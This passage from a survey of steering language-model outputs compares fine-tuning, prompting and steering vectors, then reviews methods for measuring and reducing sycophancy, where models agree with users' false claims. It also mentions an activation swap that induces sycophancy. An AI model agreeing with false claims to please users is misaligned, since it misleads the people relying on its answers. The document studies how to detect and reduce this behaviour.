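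$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The other part rewards answers that match their control token. When the task was to name an attribute directly, the average gap between target and actual shares on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.267 to 0.085, compared with 0.135 for ordinary fine-tuning. Stating the target shares in the prompt raised the gap to 0.311, presumably because a model that writes one answer at a time cannot track its previous answers across separate conversations.

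The method largely failed for stories. When the target was an even gender split across British occupations, the gap from the target was 0.34 both before and after training, or a split of about 84 to 16. The gap for sentiment fell from 0.42 to 0.32. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gender result to the models' associations between jobs and gender, which seem harder to override in longer texts. Stories are full of "he" and "she", so missing token cues cannot be the whole explanation. Training had little effect on mathematics, but the score on an instruction-following test dropped from 67.6 to 65.2.

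### Prompting as the baseline

Prompting needs no labelled texts or access to the model's internals, and a prompt can express a condition that depends on context. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 46 round objects, both plants and artefacts. The model had to say which of two objects was more like a third, either in size or in kind. The right answer for size was always the wrong one for kind, and the options were in random order, so the model could not solve the task by always favouring particular words.

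Prompts were more accurate than difference-of-means vectors, sparse autoencoder features and vectors meant to represent the task. But even when the prompted models followed the instruction accurately, they did not judge size as people do. An object's kind influenced people's judgments of its size but not the models'.

Prompting is not always the most effective method, as the drift in the Japanese conversations shows, and Bas and Novak found it slightly weaker than steering for personality traits. A new method should at least outperform a carefully written prompt at the same level of coherence, and the two are worth testing together.

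### Controlling sycophancy

A score table could reduce sycophantic praise but not sycophantic agreement, which has no token cues. To control agreement, a method needs a signal that depends on both the user's claim and the truth. The table of approaches lists the signal each could use.

| Method | Possible signal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of partial texts | The user's claim, the reply so far and the correct answer | A small classifier may not know the answer |
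| Contrast between two prompts | Logits with and without the user's opinion | The model may ignore users who are right |
| Steering vector | Activations for sycophantic and genuine agreement | The model may disagree with everyone |
| Reranking or training | Verdicts on complete replies to questions with known answers | The judge may defer to the user too |
| Prompt | An instruction to judge independently | The effect may vary with the question |

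The contrast between prompts is attractive because it uses the model's own knowledge and needs no labels. If $z_{\text{with}}$ and $z_{\text{without}}$ are the logits with and without the user's opinion, the rule would be

$$z' = z_{\text{with}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{without}} - z_{\text{with}})$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the model answers as if the user had expressed no opinion. This removes the pressure to agree, but also any useful information in what the user said. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a similar operation on activations. To suppress sycophancy, it copies the activations at a critical layer from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, and it uses the reverse swap to induce sycophancy.

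Steering vectors can have large effects. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 combinations of model and prompt tested. In the most extreme case, the rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 96.1% to 25.1%. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared steering at several places in the model with an instruction to stay truthful, and found that steering the attention heads worked best. Steering another part of each layer sometimes did worse than the baseline, even though probes there were highly accurate.

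Intervening while the model reads the prompt also seems to help. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a vector applied to the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour, one applied during the reply closed 21.0%, and both together closed 74.9%. The two vectors also differed in direction and layer, so timing may not explain the difference. But the result fits the idea that the user's claim has much of its effect before the model starts its reply.

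Models that reason at length before answering may also need steering after the prompt ends. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that a sycophantic tendency can grow, shrink or first appear during the reasoning, so the model's state at the end of the prompt does not determine whether its answer will be sycophantic.

It is less clear what these vectors change. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3 32B with ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not built to target sycophancy. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68 to 98% as much as a vector built for that purpose, although their directions were almost unrelated to that vector's. Evidently, different vectors can reduce agreement, and some may do so by making the model more sceptical in general. The test used philosophical questions, which often have no accepted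 answer, so it is hard to tell when the model should have agreed.

Prompts work better on some datasets than on others. In *SyPS* (2026), wording that discouraged sycophancy lowered it by 0.196 on one dataset but by only 0.042 on another. Paraphrases gave similar results, so the difference seems to come more from the questions than from the exact wording. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) goes beyond a plain instruction by showing the model ten worked examples of how to reason about a question that contains a presupposition, and reports a significant reduction in sycophancy.

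Tests of any of these methods must include users who make true claims. Suppose steering lowered the log-odds of agreement by the same amount for every claim. A shift large enough to lower agreement with false claims from 96.1% to 25.1% would also lower agreement with true claims from 99% to about 57%.

A sound test would therefore pair each false claim with a true one, on questions the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion. It should also include questions the model gets wrong at first, to see whether it still accepts a valid correction. Measuring accuracy and coherence on unrelated questions would reveal wider damage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that every model gave in more often when the user named a specific wrong answer than when the user only expressed doubt, although the ranking of the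 models stayed mostly the same. Comparisons between methods should so use the same set of challenges, and a rate measured with one set is weak evidence of how often a model will give in to real users.
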